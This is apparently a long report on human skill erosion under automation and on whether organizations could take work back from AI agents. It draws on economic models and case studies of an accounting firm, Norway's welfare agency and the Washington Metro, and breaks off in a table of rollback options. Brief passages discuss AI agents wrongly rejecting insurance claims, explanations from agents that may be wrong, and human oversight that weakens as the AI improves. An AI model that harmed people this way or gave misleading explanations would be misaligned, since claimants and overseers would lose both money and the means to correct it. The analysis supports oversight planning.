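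In the invented example used earlier for outages and rollbacks, the AI's output is 0.9, a practised worker's is 0.6 and an unpractised worker's is 0.3. Suppose a worker stays at 0.6 by doing half a day of manual work every two weeks, or 5% of working time. While the AI is running, this practice lowers average output by 5% of the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.015. When the AI is unavailable, the practice raises output by 0.3. If that happens 1% of the time, the average gain is 0.003, a fifth of the loss. The practice breaks even only if the AI is unavailable about 5% of the time.

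Few companies would keep a system that was down that often, so outages alone rarely justify the practice in an office where work can wait, but a small chance of a long rollback might. If the insurer has a 2% chance each year of having to withdraw its agents for two years, it can expect to be without them about 4% of the time. Outages add another 1%, and at that total the practice roughly pays for itself. If the yearly chance of a rollback is only 0.2%, the practice clearly costs more than it saves.

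### A better checker and a thinner reserve

Gan and Gan work through a richer version of this decision. In their model, an organization's staff and an automated checker both look for a particular kind of error, such as a faulty change to an important program. Three sources of evidence help to catch it: simple tests that anyone could run, the trained skill of the staff, and the checker. With the numbers they chose, the share of errors caught is

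$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{0.25 + K + G} - 1.645\right)$$

Here 0.25 stands for the simple tests, $K$ for the staff's skill and $G$ for the checker's information. $\Phi$ turns the score into a probability using the normal curve, and 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of sound items. During an interruption, $G$ drops to zero.

An extra unit of skill improves detection less when the checker already supplies plenty of evidence. By this formula, for staff with little skill ($K = 0.48$), one more unit raises detection by about 10 percentage points alongside the weakest of Gan and Gan's three checkers, but by only 0.2 points alongside the strongest. If the strongest checker is missing, the same unit adds about 16 points. The organization therefore has little reason to pay for skill while a good checker is running, but a strong reason once it stops.

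The organization in the model knows in advance that it loses 15% of its skill each period unless it replaces what it loses. It also knows that a working checker has a 3% chance of being down in the next period, and that a checker that is down has an 88% chance of staying down. In the long run the checker is down a fifth of the time, in spells that average about eight periods. The organization itself bears the lost speed when practice takes work away from the faster automated process, the expense of training and the harm from missed errors. It chooses the mix of practice and training that minimizes their total.

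The table shows what the firm chooses with each checker, and what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time. All the figures come from a simulation with invented parameters.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill ($K$) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught, checker working | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
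| Errors caught at the start of an interruption | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After 1 period | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| After 5 periods | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organization drops practice and keeps only a little training, because the first few units of training cost less than practice. When that checker fails, the organization's staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people with no specific training would catch. The organization then rebuilds quickly, and after ten periods is about six points behind the organization with the weakest checker.

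Recovery in the simulation is probably too quick, because training that begins in one period already counts in the next, whereas a new claims handler or paramedic may need months or years. Gan and Gan did not solve for the best investment when training takes longer, and an organization that foresaw a long delay might well keep more skill from the start.

Even so, giving up practice is the right choice for this organization. Over a long run of working and interrupted periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker. It does worse during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% rather than 23.0%, but it makes up for this the rest of the time. Accepting a thin reserve in exchange for a better checker is therefore reasonable if an error does the same damage whenever it happens. The simulation assumes that errors don't cluster in interruptions. The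 case for giving up practice is weaker if they do, for example because one software change both disables the checker and introduces faults.

Long interruptions give an organization less reason to build manual skill beforehand and more reason to rebuild it once an interruption has started. Gan and Gan compare two versions of the middle checker, both unavailable a fifth of the time. In the first, whether the checker works in one period doesn't affect whether it works in the next, and a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 in the model's cost units whether or not the checker is working. In the second, interruptions come in long spells, and the same unit is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. A rollback is the longest interruption of all, so an organization that reasons this way will do most of its investing after the withdrawal, too late to help with the first weeks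 of manual work.

### How large the reserve has to be

Training that starts after the AI has gone cannot help with the work that arrives before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan turn this into a simple rule. Suppose an organization needs skill $K^*$ to do the work acceptably, a share $q$ of its skill survives each period, and new training first counts $L$ periods after the interruption begins. If it starts with skill $K$, it has $qK$ left after one period, $q^2K$ after two and $q^{L-1}K$ in the last period before the new training counts. That last amount must still be enough, so

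$$K \geq \frac{K^*}{q^{L-1}}$$

If 90% of skill survives each period and training takes four periods, the organization must start with $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.372, times the skill it requires. If it starts with exactly the required amount, its skill falls to 90%, 81% and then 73% of the requirement before training adds any.

The buffer grows quickly with training time. If skill is lost at 5% a month, the organization needs about 1.3 times the required skill for work that takes six months to learn, and about 3.3 times for work that takes two years. Trainees already in training reduce the buffer. In the four-period example, if earlier hires add a tenth of the requirement each period, they exactly replace what is lost, and the organization can start with no buffer.

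Gan and Gan also assume that working by hand during the interruption does nothing to maintain skill. This may be fair for a short outage, but in a rollback staff do the work manually every day and would probably improve. The organization could then manage without the extra 37%. It would still need the full requirement on the first day, and retraining people later would not help meet it.

An organization that minimizes its expected costs won't necessarily keep enough skill for its staff to catch at least half of the errors whenever an interruption begins. Gan and Gan therefore calculate what it would cost to make this a minimum standard. The standard adds nothing to costs with the weakest or the middle checker, because the organization already holds enough skill. With the strongest, it adds 0.106 per period to a cost of 0.701, or about 15%. In this simulation, the total of 0.807 is still well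 below the 1.203 that the organization would pay with the middle checker.

An organization can also meet such a standard without holding more skill. If it accepts false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5%, staff who have just lost the strongest checker catch 50.6% of errors rather than 21.5%. An insurer could similarly send more valid claims for a second look and pay them later. It could also stop paying claims until help arrives. Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve may not be needed where a pause is safe.

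### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

Gan and Gan treat the organization's skill as one stock, whereas Singh and colleagues ask which workers' skills a firm would preserve. Their two-period model focuses on workers who are less productive than the AI. In each period, the firm decides how much of the work to route through each worker, which they call engagement. Engaging a less productive worker lowers output while the AI is running but also affects how much skill that worker has later.

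The AI's capability $\alpha$ and its probability of failure $\pi$ affect the firm's decision in different ways. A worker with skill $s$ and engagement $h$ (from 0 to 1) moves to

$$s + (1-\pi)\left[h(\varphi\pi + \gamma) - \gamma\right](\alpha - s)$$

in the next period, where $\gamma$ is the rate of forgetting and $\varphi$ the rate of learning. Skill stays level when $h = \gamma/(\varphi\pi + \gamma)$. In one of the paper's examples, $\gamma$ is 0.3 and $\varphi$ is 0.5. If the AI fails 45% of the time, an engagement of 57% is enough to keep skill level, but if it fails 1% of the time, the worker needs 98%. A more reliable AI makes the skill less useful and also more expensive to maintain, because each failure is a chance to practise.

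If workers can't leave, the firm wants them only as a fallback. It picks a target level of skill and engages each worker just enough to reach it. The least skilled get the most engagement because they have the most to learn and their wages are lower. The most skilled get none if they would still be above the target after a period of forgetting. The firm deliberately lets their skills decline because it doesn't need that much skill in a fallback.

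This target depends on how reliable the AI will be, but not on how capable it will be when it works, because the worker's skill matters in the second period only when the AI fails. In the same example, the paper's formula implies that the firm stops engaging anyone if it expects a failure rate below about 10% in the second period. Most companies would expect a far more reliable system before letting it run a process, so on those numbers they would keep no fallback.

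The two papers disagree about why a better AI leads firms to keep less skill. In Gan and Gan's account, skilled staff still catch a few errors while the checker works, so a more informative checker makes the staff less valuable even if it breaks down just as often. In Singh and colleagues' account, less productive workers add nothing while the AI works, so their skill loses value only if the AI fails less often. The first account seems closer to the review of AI-written code, and the second to claims that an agent settles alone.

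A firm's priorities can reverse when workers are free to leave. Singh and colleagues assume two identical firms that pay the same wage for the same skill, so they can compete for workers only by offering jobs in which people learn more. The firms then engage mainly workers just below the AI's level, because keeping them involved reduces output only slightly and the extra skill raises their future wages the most. A more capable AI now increases engagement, because workers have more to learn, while a more reliable one can increase or reduce it.

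This competition helps fallback only if workers care a lot about learning. If they don't, a firm gains few recruits by training people and loses some of its investment when they leave, so it trains no more than it would if workers couldn't leave, and usually less. In one of the paper's examples, one of two identical firms engages its workers fully in the first period and the other not at all. The firm that doesn't train earns more (7.732 per worker, against 7.465) because it later hires workers the other has trained. An insurer that counts on recruiting experienced handlers after a rollback is in the same position as the firm that doesn't train.

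Some of the model's assumptions fit a rollback badly. It assumes that everyone knows from the start how the AI will develop and that the AI never becomes less reliable, which rules out a withdrawal. It also assumes that workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill without practice, whereas tests of airline pilots suggest that long experience does not guarantee current skill. When workers can't leave, the firm stops engaging them in the second period only because the model ends there. Real firms have no final period, although a manager who is about to change jobs is in a similar position.

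### Bearing all of the harm or only part of it

The organization in Gan and Gan's table bears all the harm from errors that its staff miss, and it still keeps little skill in reserve when its checker is good. A firm that can leave some of the harm to customers or the public keeps less. With the middle checker, an organization that bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its staff catch 23% of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 50%. An organization that bears less than about 3.4% of the harm never invests in skill.

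These two causes call for different remedies. In that example, making the firm liable for all the harm would raise detection from 23% to 50%. It would not raise detection at the organization with the strongest checker, which is already fully liable and catches 21.5% of errors. A regulator that wanted that organization to catch more would have to set a minimum standard and justify the cost. That would be fairly easy for ambulance dispatch, where an interruption may kill people within minutes, but hard for spoiled food. Firms that bear only part of the harm would also resist a standard more, because meeting it would add more to their costs. With the strongest checker, catching half of all errors would cost a firm that bears 30% of the harm an extra 0.190 per period, compared with 0.106 for a fully liable firm.

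Sometimes the firm will eventually bear the harm, but the manager who makes the decision won't. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who chooses how heavily a worker uses AI. In the model, the more the worker relies on AI, the less skill she keeps, and a worker who uses it for half her work ends up with half her potential skill. The AI never fails, and skill is valuable to the firm only because it contributes to everyday output, with or without the tool.

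Even a patient decision-maker who foresees the loss may accept it. Caosun and Aral give parameters for a tool that helps beginners and experts equally, where skill adjusts at 30% a year and the decision-maker discounts the future at 10% a year. If the tool's own contribution $\alpha$ equals the worker's full unaided output, the best choice under their formulas is to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output rises by 11% at first and stays above its old level for almost seven years. It then settles about 1.6% lower than if the firm had never adopted AI. At this discount rate, the early gains outweigh the small permanent loss. But the worker's unaided output has fallen by 12.5%. If the firm withdrew the tool, she would need 2.3 years of unaided work to recover half of that.

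The "augmentation trap" in the title is a worse outcome, in which the worker would have been better off over a lifetime without AI. Workers who choose their own AI use never fall into it. It can arise when the person in charge is more impatient than the worker or ignores what the worker's skill is worth outside the job. In one example, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker's skill ends up at 0.75 of its potential under the manager's choice and 0.86 under her own.

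*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends this argument from one worker to a whole organization, which bears the cost over careers much longer than a manager's stay. In every scenario without an apprenticeship scheme, the saving is worth more than ten times the measurable cost at the manager's discount rate. No account records the cost to the organization, so the manager is not mistaken about any figure. Liability for errors would not change that by itself. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' bonuses or promotions to how well their staff can work unaided several years later, which would require regular tests that most firms don't run.

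### Paying people to stay alert

A firm that wants its reviewers to stay in practice must also get them to check the AI's work properly, because approving it without a proper check gives them no practice. Suppose the firm pays a reviewer a bonus for each correct result. A careful check takes effort that she values at one dollar, and it always catches an error. It changes the result only if the AI was wrong, which happens with probability $p$, so checking earns her an average of $p$ times the bonus. She will therefore check only if the bonus is at least $1/p$ dollars. That is 20 dollars a claim if the AI errs once in 20 claims, and 1,000 dollars a claim if it errs once in 1,000. The firm would pay the 1,000 dollars on almost every claim, because almost every result is correct.

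Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational company may respond by delaying adoption, choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures. A company that takes the last option also gives up whatever skill its workers would have kept by checking the AI's work.

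Better-designed bonuses don't remove the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the results, the amount needed to sustain any real effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate $p$ approaches zero. Their general lower bound on that amount still rises, though more slowly than $1/p$.

They propose planting errors instead. If one claim in 20 contains a planted error and a reviewer earns 20 dollars for catching it, checking earns an average of a dollar a claim, however accurate the AI is. The planted errors have to look like natural ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore the rest. Even if the scheme works, it mainly trains people to find mistakes in finished work, and a handler who can do that may still struggle to settle a claim from scratch.

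Experiments suggest that people try less when the AI is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately. Those with the worse AI spent more time on them and were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

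Neither result shows that people relax because of money. They may relax because they trust the tool, and some professionals check carefully out of pride or fear of blame. The bonus calculation leaves out such motives, so it overstates the cost of keeping people alert. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone are not enough when the AI rarely fails. The recruiter result fits that view, since the effect came mainly from experienced recruiters.

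### What the firm would have to know

All these calculations require the firm to know how often its AI will be missing. It can count past outages, but it has no such record for rollbacks if none has ever happened. In the insurer's example, practice roughly paid for itself if the chance of a rollback was 2% a year, and clearly did not at 0.2%. Ten years without a rollback would hardly help to decide between the two, because the chance of that is 82% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower one. A manager who wants to save money can therefore pick the lower figure in good faith. A minimum standard like Gan and Gan's is more useful for rollbacks than a cost calculation because nobody has to estimate the probability to apply it, although someone still has to decide that the process is important enough to need one.

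The firm would also have to know how fast its staff are losing skill, and all three models assume that it does. Caosun and Aral conclude that raising awareness won't prevent the loss, because a fully informed decision-maker may still choose it. That applies to a firm that knows its rate of loss, but the accounting firm that withdrew its automation software had not noticed the erosion, and a warning might have changed its decision. A firm that underestimates the loss will keep even less skill than these models predict. A firm can also overestimate the loss. Experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no significant decline after their detection tool was removed, so a firm that assumed a loss of 15% a period for staff like them would pay for practice they didn't need.

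Better AI does not always reduce the value of skill, because some tools are worth more in expert hands. Caosun and Aral give experienced doctors with diagnostic AI as an example. A hospital with such a tool has a reason to maintain its doctors' skills even if the tool never fails. Gan and Gan's result can also reverse when an organization limits false alarms to below about 2.3% and catches less than half of the errors. Under such a strict limit, a little more evidence of one kind can make the other kind more useful. A firm can find out which case applies by testing its staff with and without the tool.

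In Gan and Gan's model, interruptions also occur at a rate the firm cannot influence. They acknowledge that practised staff might restore a failed checker sooner, which would make skill more valuable than they estimate. A rollback departs further from the model, because the firm itself usually decides on it. A firm with no one left to do the work has a strong reason to postpone that decision, even when the AI is doing harm. Letting the fallback run down can therefore prolong the damage from an unsafe system, and none of the three models includes that damage.

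No one has shown that firms actually reason this way. The models show that a thin reserve can be a deliberate and sensible choice, but neglect would produce one too. A firm's records should show which it was, because a firm that chose its reserve would have estimates of how often the AI will be unavailable, how fast skills fade and how long training takes. The evidence from aviation points to neglect, since most of the US airlines that auditors visited had not analysed their own data on autopilot use.

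## What happened when organizations took work back

The accounting firm that withdrew its automation software is probably the best-documented case of an office returning to manual work. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), and knew of no earlier research on skills found to be missing after automation is removed. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) adds further interviews and tries to explain why nobody had noticed the loss.

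### An accounting firm without its software

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, is a Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees that does accounting for other companies. This includes fixed-asset accounting, which records how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over the years. Finnish rules make this difficult because a company may write off part of an asset's value in its accounts now but deduct it for tax later. Accountants have to track the difference and adjust for it, or it grows each year and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing.

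In 2008, AccComp introduced a program for this work. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The program calculated the rest, filled in a copy of the tax form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. It worked so well that the tax office rarely had any questions. One experienced accountant said she "didn't have to think about anything at all".

As a precaution, AccComp made one accountant the program's "key user", who attended outside courses and taught colleagues about new rules. The program could also display the logic behind its calculations. But the accountants rarely looked at these explanations, the outside courses were optional for everyone except the key user, and nobody tested what the staff knew. One accountant recalled not paying attention during internal training because the software already handled the rules. She and a colleague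 had joined at about the time the program arrived, so their problem was partly never-skilling, meaning that they had never fully learned the harder cases.

In 2015, senior managers dropped the program because they wanted the whole firm to use one accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so staff had to do much of the work in Excel. The managers did not realize how much the old program had done, and the accountants could not tell them because they didn't fully know either. One accountant remembered that the planners had left out a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences in depreciation. The key user disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise.

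Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began to ask why figures in the balance sheets didn't match. The accountants had not known that the differences needed to be allocated, so nobody had done it. One accountant said it took a year to notice, and by then two years of allocations were missing. AccComp had to call in consultants from the vendor whose program it had just dropped. The consultants traced the missing amounts with an Excel model and produced correct tax reports. One accountant believed the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

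AccComp's staff started manual work right away and seemed to manage for months. If an insurer withdrew its AI agents, its staff could likewise send payments on the first day and not discover the mistakes in them until much later. The volume of work completed after a rollback is therefore a poor measure of fallback capacity unless somebody also checks the results.

### How reliance fed on itself

To explain the loss, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use a pattern from management theory called "shifting the burden". A quick fix relieves a symptom but weakens the lasting remedy, as when a tired person drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly. Their model has four feedback loops:

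- The mindfulness loop. Because the work is hard, accountants follow each step closely, keep up with the law and check the results. Their skill gradually grows, and the work becomes easier.
- The reliance loop. Because the work is hard, accountants hand it to the software, and it becomes easier at once.
- The individual skill-erosion loop. As accountants rely on the software more, they become complacent and pay less attention. Their skill falls, so the work would be harder to do by hand, and they have more reason to rely on the software.
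- The organizational skill-erosion loop. The software improves the firm's results, so managers also become complacent. They stop insisting on training, and the staff pay even less attention.

The mindfulness and reliance loops are competing solutions to the same problem, and reliance has the advantage because it helps immediately. The two erosion loops can then continue for as long as the software works.

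According to this model, several features that make software good also make people rely on it more. AccComp's program seldom failed and could handle complicated cases. Even its explanations, which were supposed to keep users informed, encouraged reliance because the accountants knew they could look something up if they needed to. An AI agent that explains each of its decisions could have the same effect on employees who never read the explanations.

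This account fits neglect better than a deliberate choice to keep a small reserve, because the team leader said that nobody had recognized the danger while the software was in use. But the model cannot show how fast skills fade, because its arrows have no quantities attached. The researchers also built it from the same interviews that it explains. They later presented it to professional accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their work. This feedback supports the model's plausibility and usefulness but does not test its predictions.

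Since skills are hard to measure, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that managers look for falling attention instead. Warning signs would be that employees cannot describe what the software does, have stopped following changes in the rules or no longer check the results. AccComp showed all three signs. They are easy to look for, but an attentive employee may still be unable to do the work without the software.

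### Two years of relearning

The accountants learned partly from the old program. They could still open it offline to view longstanding clients' records, and they copied its forms into Excel to reconstruct its calculations. This helped with fairly simple cases. They also read tax regulations and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments for help and bought advice from the vendor on the hardest cases. AccComp ran workshops on example cases, made Chamber of Commerce courses compulsory and told the accountants to write manuals.

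In November 2016, experienced accountants were still struggling. By mid-2017, about two years after AccComp gave up the program, their skills were clearly improving, but neither paper gives a date for full recovery. The accountants were qualified and had stayed at the firm, and their unit's director was highly proficient in fixed-asset accounting. A firm that had to hire beginners would probably need longer.

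Some of the difficulty came from poor planning. If AccComp had listed everything the old program did before dropping it, someone could have spotted the missing allocations even if the accountants were no more skilled. Managers also rejected the accountants' request to build the missing functions into the new system because they thought people should hold that knowledge.

Regaining the skill may not have been worth the effort. The accounting manager said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were thin and that manual fixed-asset work took a lot of time. But he saw some good in a "return to the roots", because people who understand the calculations can tell when software gets one wrong. AccComp later tried to automate the repetitive parts again, this time with the know-how spread across the team.

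The evidence comes from one firm and 16 informants, 13 of them at AccComp. Only four had experienced the skill loss themselves. They described it from memory in interviews between 2016 and 2020, and nobody tested their skills before, during or after the years of automation. The two papers give different lengths for AccComp's use of the program, over a decade in the first and seven years in the second. The accountants had wanted to keep the program, which gave them a reason to stress how badly the change went, although few professionals would invent a story in which they forgot part of their own job.

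The software followed rules that people had written, so its logic was easier to reconstruct than a language model's would be. Reconstructing it still took the accountants a long time.

### A welfare agency hires its own developers

Outsourcing provides more cases, because a company that gives work to a contractor also stops doing it. Bringing that work back in-house is called backsourcing. Molléri, Lassenius and Jørgensen (2021), in *Backsourcing of Software Development*, found only 17 papers on backsourcing in information technology. These papers covered 26 cases, six of them about software development. Lassenius, Mohagheghi and Seide Molléri (2025) later studied one large case in detail in *Bringing it home*.

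NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, pays pensions and other benefits and manages a third of the state budget. After its creation in 2006, it hired contractors to develop and maintain most of its software. In 2016, contractors were responsible for 91% of the software components that NAV reviewed. NAV's own employees were not allowed to change the code, and one manager said they had to trust technical proposals they could not understand. Outside consultants had criticized the high costs, and a new IT director set out to bring the work back.

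NAV took over more than 100 systems, mostly between early 2017 and the end of 2019, with one group following in early 2021. Each group took between six months and a little over two years. NAV placed its new developers in the contractors' teams, where they learned the systems by working alongside the contractors. The transfer of knowledge took two to six months, although some interviewees thought a new developer needed up to two years to become fully productive.

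The contractors cooperated, partly because NAV gave them reasons to. It let their contracts run out rather than ending them early, and used options to extend some where its own teams weren't ready. It paid the contractors by the hour for teaching and removed penalties for critical faults so that NAV's developers could work on the code during the handover. Afterwards it kept hiring individual consultants from many of the same companies. NAV did not try to recruit the contractors' employees directly, but some applied for its jobs, including senior developers and people who knew its old mainframe systems.

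| | Before | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers employed by NAV | 90 (2017) | 309 |
| Total IT work, in person-years | about 1,400 (2014) | about 1,750 |
| Share of that work done by NAV's own staff | 39% (2014) | 72% |
| Main software releases | four a year | continuous in most areas |

NAV had wanted to save money, but its total spending on IT staff and consultants stayed about the same. They did 25% more work, so each person-year should have cost about 20% less. The study also reports that the average cost fell from 1.8 to 1.1 million kroner, a steeper drop that doesn't fit with flat spending. NAV became much faster at small changes. One contractor estimated that even the smallest change had taken more than 20 hours under the old contract, and that a single developer could now make it in one or two hours.

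People at NAV disagreed more about the quality of the work. Of those who gave an opinion, 25 thought it had improved, 12 saw no change and eight were concerned that it had fallen. Twenty thought productivity was higher and 11 thought it was lower. NAV also introduced new working methods and a new technical platform during the same years, so the improvements may have had little to do with who employed the developers.

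NAV's experience with recruitment is encouraging. In 2016, it did not think it could hire developers for its mainframe systems, but it managed to. NAV also had a good foundation, because it had always operated the systems itself and had kept officials who knew the benefit rules. Staff in four areas thought they already knew their systems well enough and mainly lacked programmers. An organization that has automated a whole process may have no one left who knows the rules or the systems.

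Taking work back can also lead knowledgeable staff to leave. NAV abolished the role of functional advisor, whose holders understood both the benefits and the systems. Many of them left, and colleagues regretted the loss.

The three researchers, one of whom works for NAV, chose the case because the Norwegian press had presented it as a success. Most other published cases are also successes. Lassenius and colleagues note that an earlier review found only one failure, in which a client depended so heavily on its supplier that it could not leave a contract it didn't want. Many more such failures may have gone unnoticed, because an organization that cannot leave its supplier looks from outside like any other customer. A company that wanted to withdraw its AI but couldn't would be similarly hard to identify.

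### Leaving early and learning from suppliers

NAV waited for its contracts to expire, but some companies leave much sooner. JPMorgan Chase ended a seven-year, $5 billion contract with IBM after only 21 months, according to press reports collected in *Understanding IT Backsourcing Decision* (Wong, 2008). The reported reasons included new management, a merger and a loss of control. After such a short time, many people at the bank presumably still remembered how to run the systems, an advantage NAV lacked. But the early exit does not show how well the systems ran afterwards.

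Leaving a contract early can be expensive. Wong reports that the insurer Farmers Group paid $4 million in fees and penalties to leave one contract, and that Chase Manhattan Bank paid $15 million to leave another. The research firm Gartner estimated that bringing work back costs 2% to 15% of a contract's annual value. For a contract the size of JPMorgan's, which averaged about $714 million a year, that would be $14 million to $107 million. These sums are small compared with the contract itself, so money may be less of an obstacle than finding staff. Bank One hired more than 600 IT employees when it ended its contracts with IBM and AT&T.

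In two studies that Wong cites, only 22% and 34% of organizations that left a contract early took the work back. The others presumably found another supplier, which solves the immediate problem but doesn't restore their own ability to do the work.

Companies that take work back are less prepared to learn it than their suppliers were, according to Ejodame and Oshri in *Understanding knowledge re-integration in backsourcing*. Suppliers regularly take over clients' work and have methods for learning it, but a client may take work back only once, after the experts who would have understood the supplier's explanations have moved on. They studied seven cases at five companies, using 14 interviews, nine of them at the same company.

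One bank outsourced its savings account processing for 11 years. At the bank's request, the supplier replaced the paper process with a fully automated one, and the bank no longer had the people or systems to do the work itself. Its managers still found it easy to train people when the work came back, because the task followed fixed steps set out in manuals and scripts. A chemical distributor that took back its freight planning after five years trained its employees in one day.

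Neither company went back to manual work, though. The bank's employees filled in forms in a software application and followed its instructions, and the distributor's training covered how to use a new program. These cases show that a company can quickly learn to run an automated process that a supplier used to run for it. They have little bearing on whether it could manage without the automation.

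The same bank had more trouble with the accounts of customers who had died. Each step was simple enough for the bank to hire people without degrees, but one death could involve a mortgage, a credit card and an insurance policy, each handled by a different department, and the order of the steps varied from case to case. A manager admitted that the bank was "guilty of always underestimating how complex these processes really are". Insurance claims may be similar, because the rules are easy to learn but the exceptions take much longer to learn.

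Other companies took back technical work in stages. A pharmaceutical company ran a pilot in 2010 to test whether it could manage its own servers to the required standard, and brought more work in-house when the pilot succeeded. An insurer needed up to 12 months to take back its data centre and other operations. In both cases the supplier was still in business and could answer questions. In *Understanding knowledge re-integration in information systems backsourcing*, Ejodame (2017) surveyed 120 British companies and concluded that success depends just as much on the supplier's ability to pass on what it knows.

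### Washington's train operators

The Washington Metro was able to return to manual driving without hiring or learning from a supplier because it had always kept train operators in the cabs. Computers had normally driven its trains since the system opened in 1976. On June 22, 2009, a train hit the back of a standing train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that track circuit modules, part of the equipment that detects where trains are, had failed. After the crash, operators started and stopped the trains by hand, according to NBC Washington's *Metro Wants to Bring Back Train Automation*.

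Operators on the Washington, D.C., Metro drove trains manually for more than 15 years. Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the Green and Yellow lines in May 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). The remaining lines followed on June 15, 2025, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025). An earlier timetable would have automated all lines by March 2024, according to Reason's *After 12 Years of False Starts, D.C. Metro Once Again Plots Return*.

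This rollback worked in that the Metro kept running. Each train needed one driver, who was already on board. The case is weaker evidence that the operators had kept their skill, since a few weeks of clumsy driving in 2009 would have mattered little in a rollback that lasted so long. The rollback was also limited. The Metro has separate automatic systems for keeping trains apart, routing them and driving them, and it withdrew only the driving system. Operators in their cabs could not have replaced the other two.

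The driving system had not caused the crash, according to Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025). The Metro therefore stopped using a component that had worked, and still had to repair the faulty one. A broad withdrawal was sensible at first, because nobody can be sure right after a crash which component is at fault, but it is harder to justify continuing it for years after the investigators published their findings in 2010.

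Trips took longer when operators drove the trains manually. Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* reports that automatic driving cut the end-to-end journey on the Red Line by eight minutes, and that the Metro expected to save one or two minutes on the Yellow and Green lines. Some of this may be due to higher speeds, because the Metro also went back to its original maximum of 75 miles an hour. Its general manager said that automatic driving was cheaper too, but did not say by how much.

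Returning to manual driving may also have reduced safety. The Metro expected automation to stop trains from running red signals, and it reported that no automatically driven train had done so in the first six months. But automatically driven trains overran stations 40 times in the first ten days on the Red Line and 25 times in the first ten days on the Green and Yellow lines, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025).

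The Metro's operators must have been unusually well practised in manual driving when automation returned, since many of them had probably never driven any other way. That advantage will shrink as they drive less. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2024) noted that the Metro's draft plan for automatic driving kept manual mode for several situations. How much practice this gives operators depends on how often those situations arise.

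### Contractors and AI vendors

NAV could learn from its contractors because their employees did the work every day. Those employees could sit next to a new developer, explain an odd piece of code and, in some cases, join NAV. A company that withdraws an AI agent may have no such people to learn from, because the developer of a general-purpose model can supply agents that settle insurance claims without employing anyone who has done that work.

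AccComp's software vendor sold a program, but its consultants also understood fixed-asset accounting well enough to correct the errors, presumably because the vendor had to update the program's rules whenever tax law changed. A vendor that specializes in AI for insurers might likewise employ some former claims handlers, who could help one customer in trouble but probably not all its customers at once.

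NAV also had time for the handover. Its contractors kept the systems running while its own developers learned, so it continued to pay benefits throughout. An insurer that replaced its AI agents to cut costs could arrange a similar overlap. If it had to stop the agents because they were doing harm, its employees would have to learn the work while clearing the claims.

In another respect, an AI agent may be easier to replace than a contractor. NAV's contractors had written plenty of documentation, but much of the knowledge stayed in their employees' heads, which made switching contractors expensive. An AI agent's instructions are already in writing, and its operator can record every claim it handles. Copying the instructions and records costs almost nothing. The agent also has no job to protect, while a contractor about to lose a client may hold back information or make a counteroffer to an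 employee the client wants to hire.

A company has to secure those files before the contract ends. AccComp could study its old program because it still had offline access to the client records. An AI vendor might delete a former customer's records or keep the agents' instructions secret. The customer would then have even less to work from than the documentation a contractor leaves behind.

People can also learn only so much from the records. AccComp's old files were enough to work out only the simpler cases, even though the program behind them followed fixed rules. An AI agent's files would leave out whatever logic lies in the model, and the agent's explanation of a decision may be wrong. A new claims handler can ask an experienced colleague what would have changed a decision. She could also ask the agent while it was still running, and it might answer very well, but after a rollback she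 would have only the answers that somebody had saved.

Good records are most useful to people who already know something about the work. NAV's benefits experts could judge whether a system did what the law required, and AccComp's director could see that her accountants didn't know where their figures came from. An insurer that kept even two or three experienced claims handlers would have someone to interpret the agents' files and teach the others. Those few handlers could not process all the claims from a cyclone by themselves, but without them the insurer might take months to find out that it was paying the wrong amounts.

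## Whether an unsafe AI deployment can be rolled back

An insurer that finds its AI agents wrongly rejecting claims can try other options before going back to manual work. It could return to an earlier version of the model, switch to another vendor's model or use simpler software. It could also settle only urgent claims, or stop settling claims for a while. Each option depends on something the insurer may no longer have and can leave part of the problem in place.

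| Option | What must still exist | What it may not cure |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | The old version, and instructions that work with it | Faults older than the last update |
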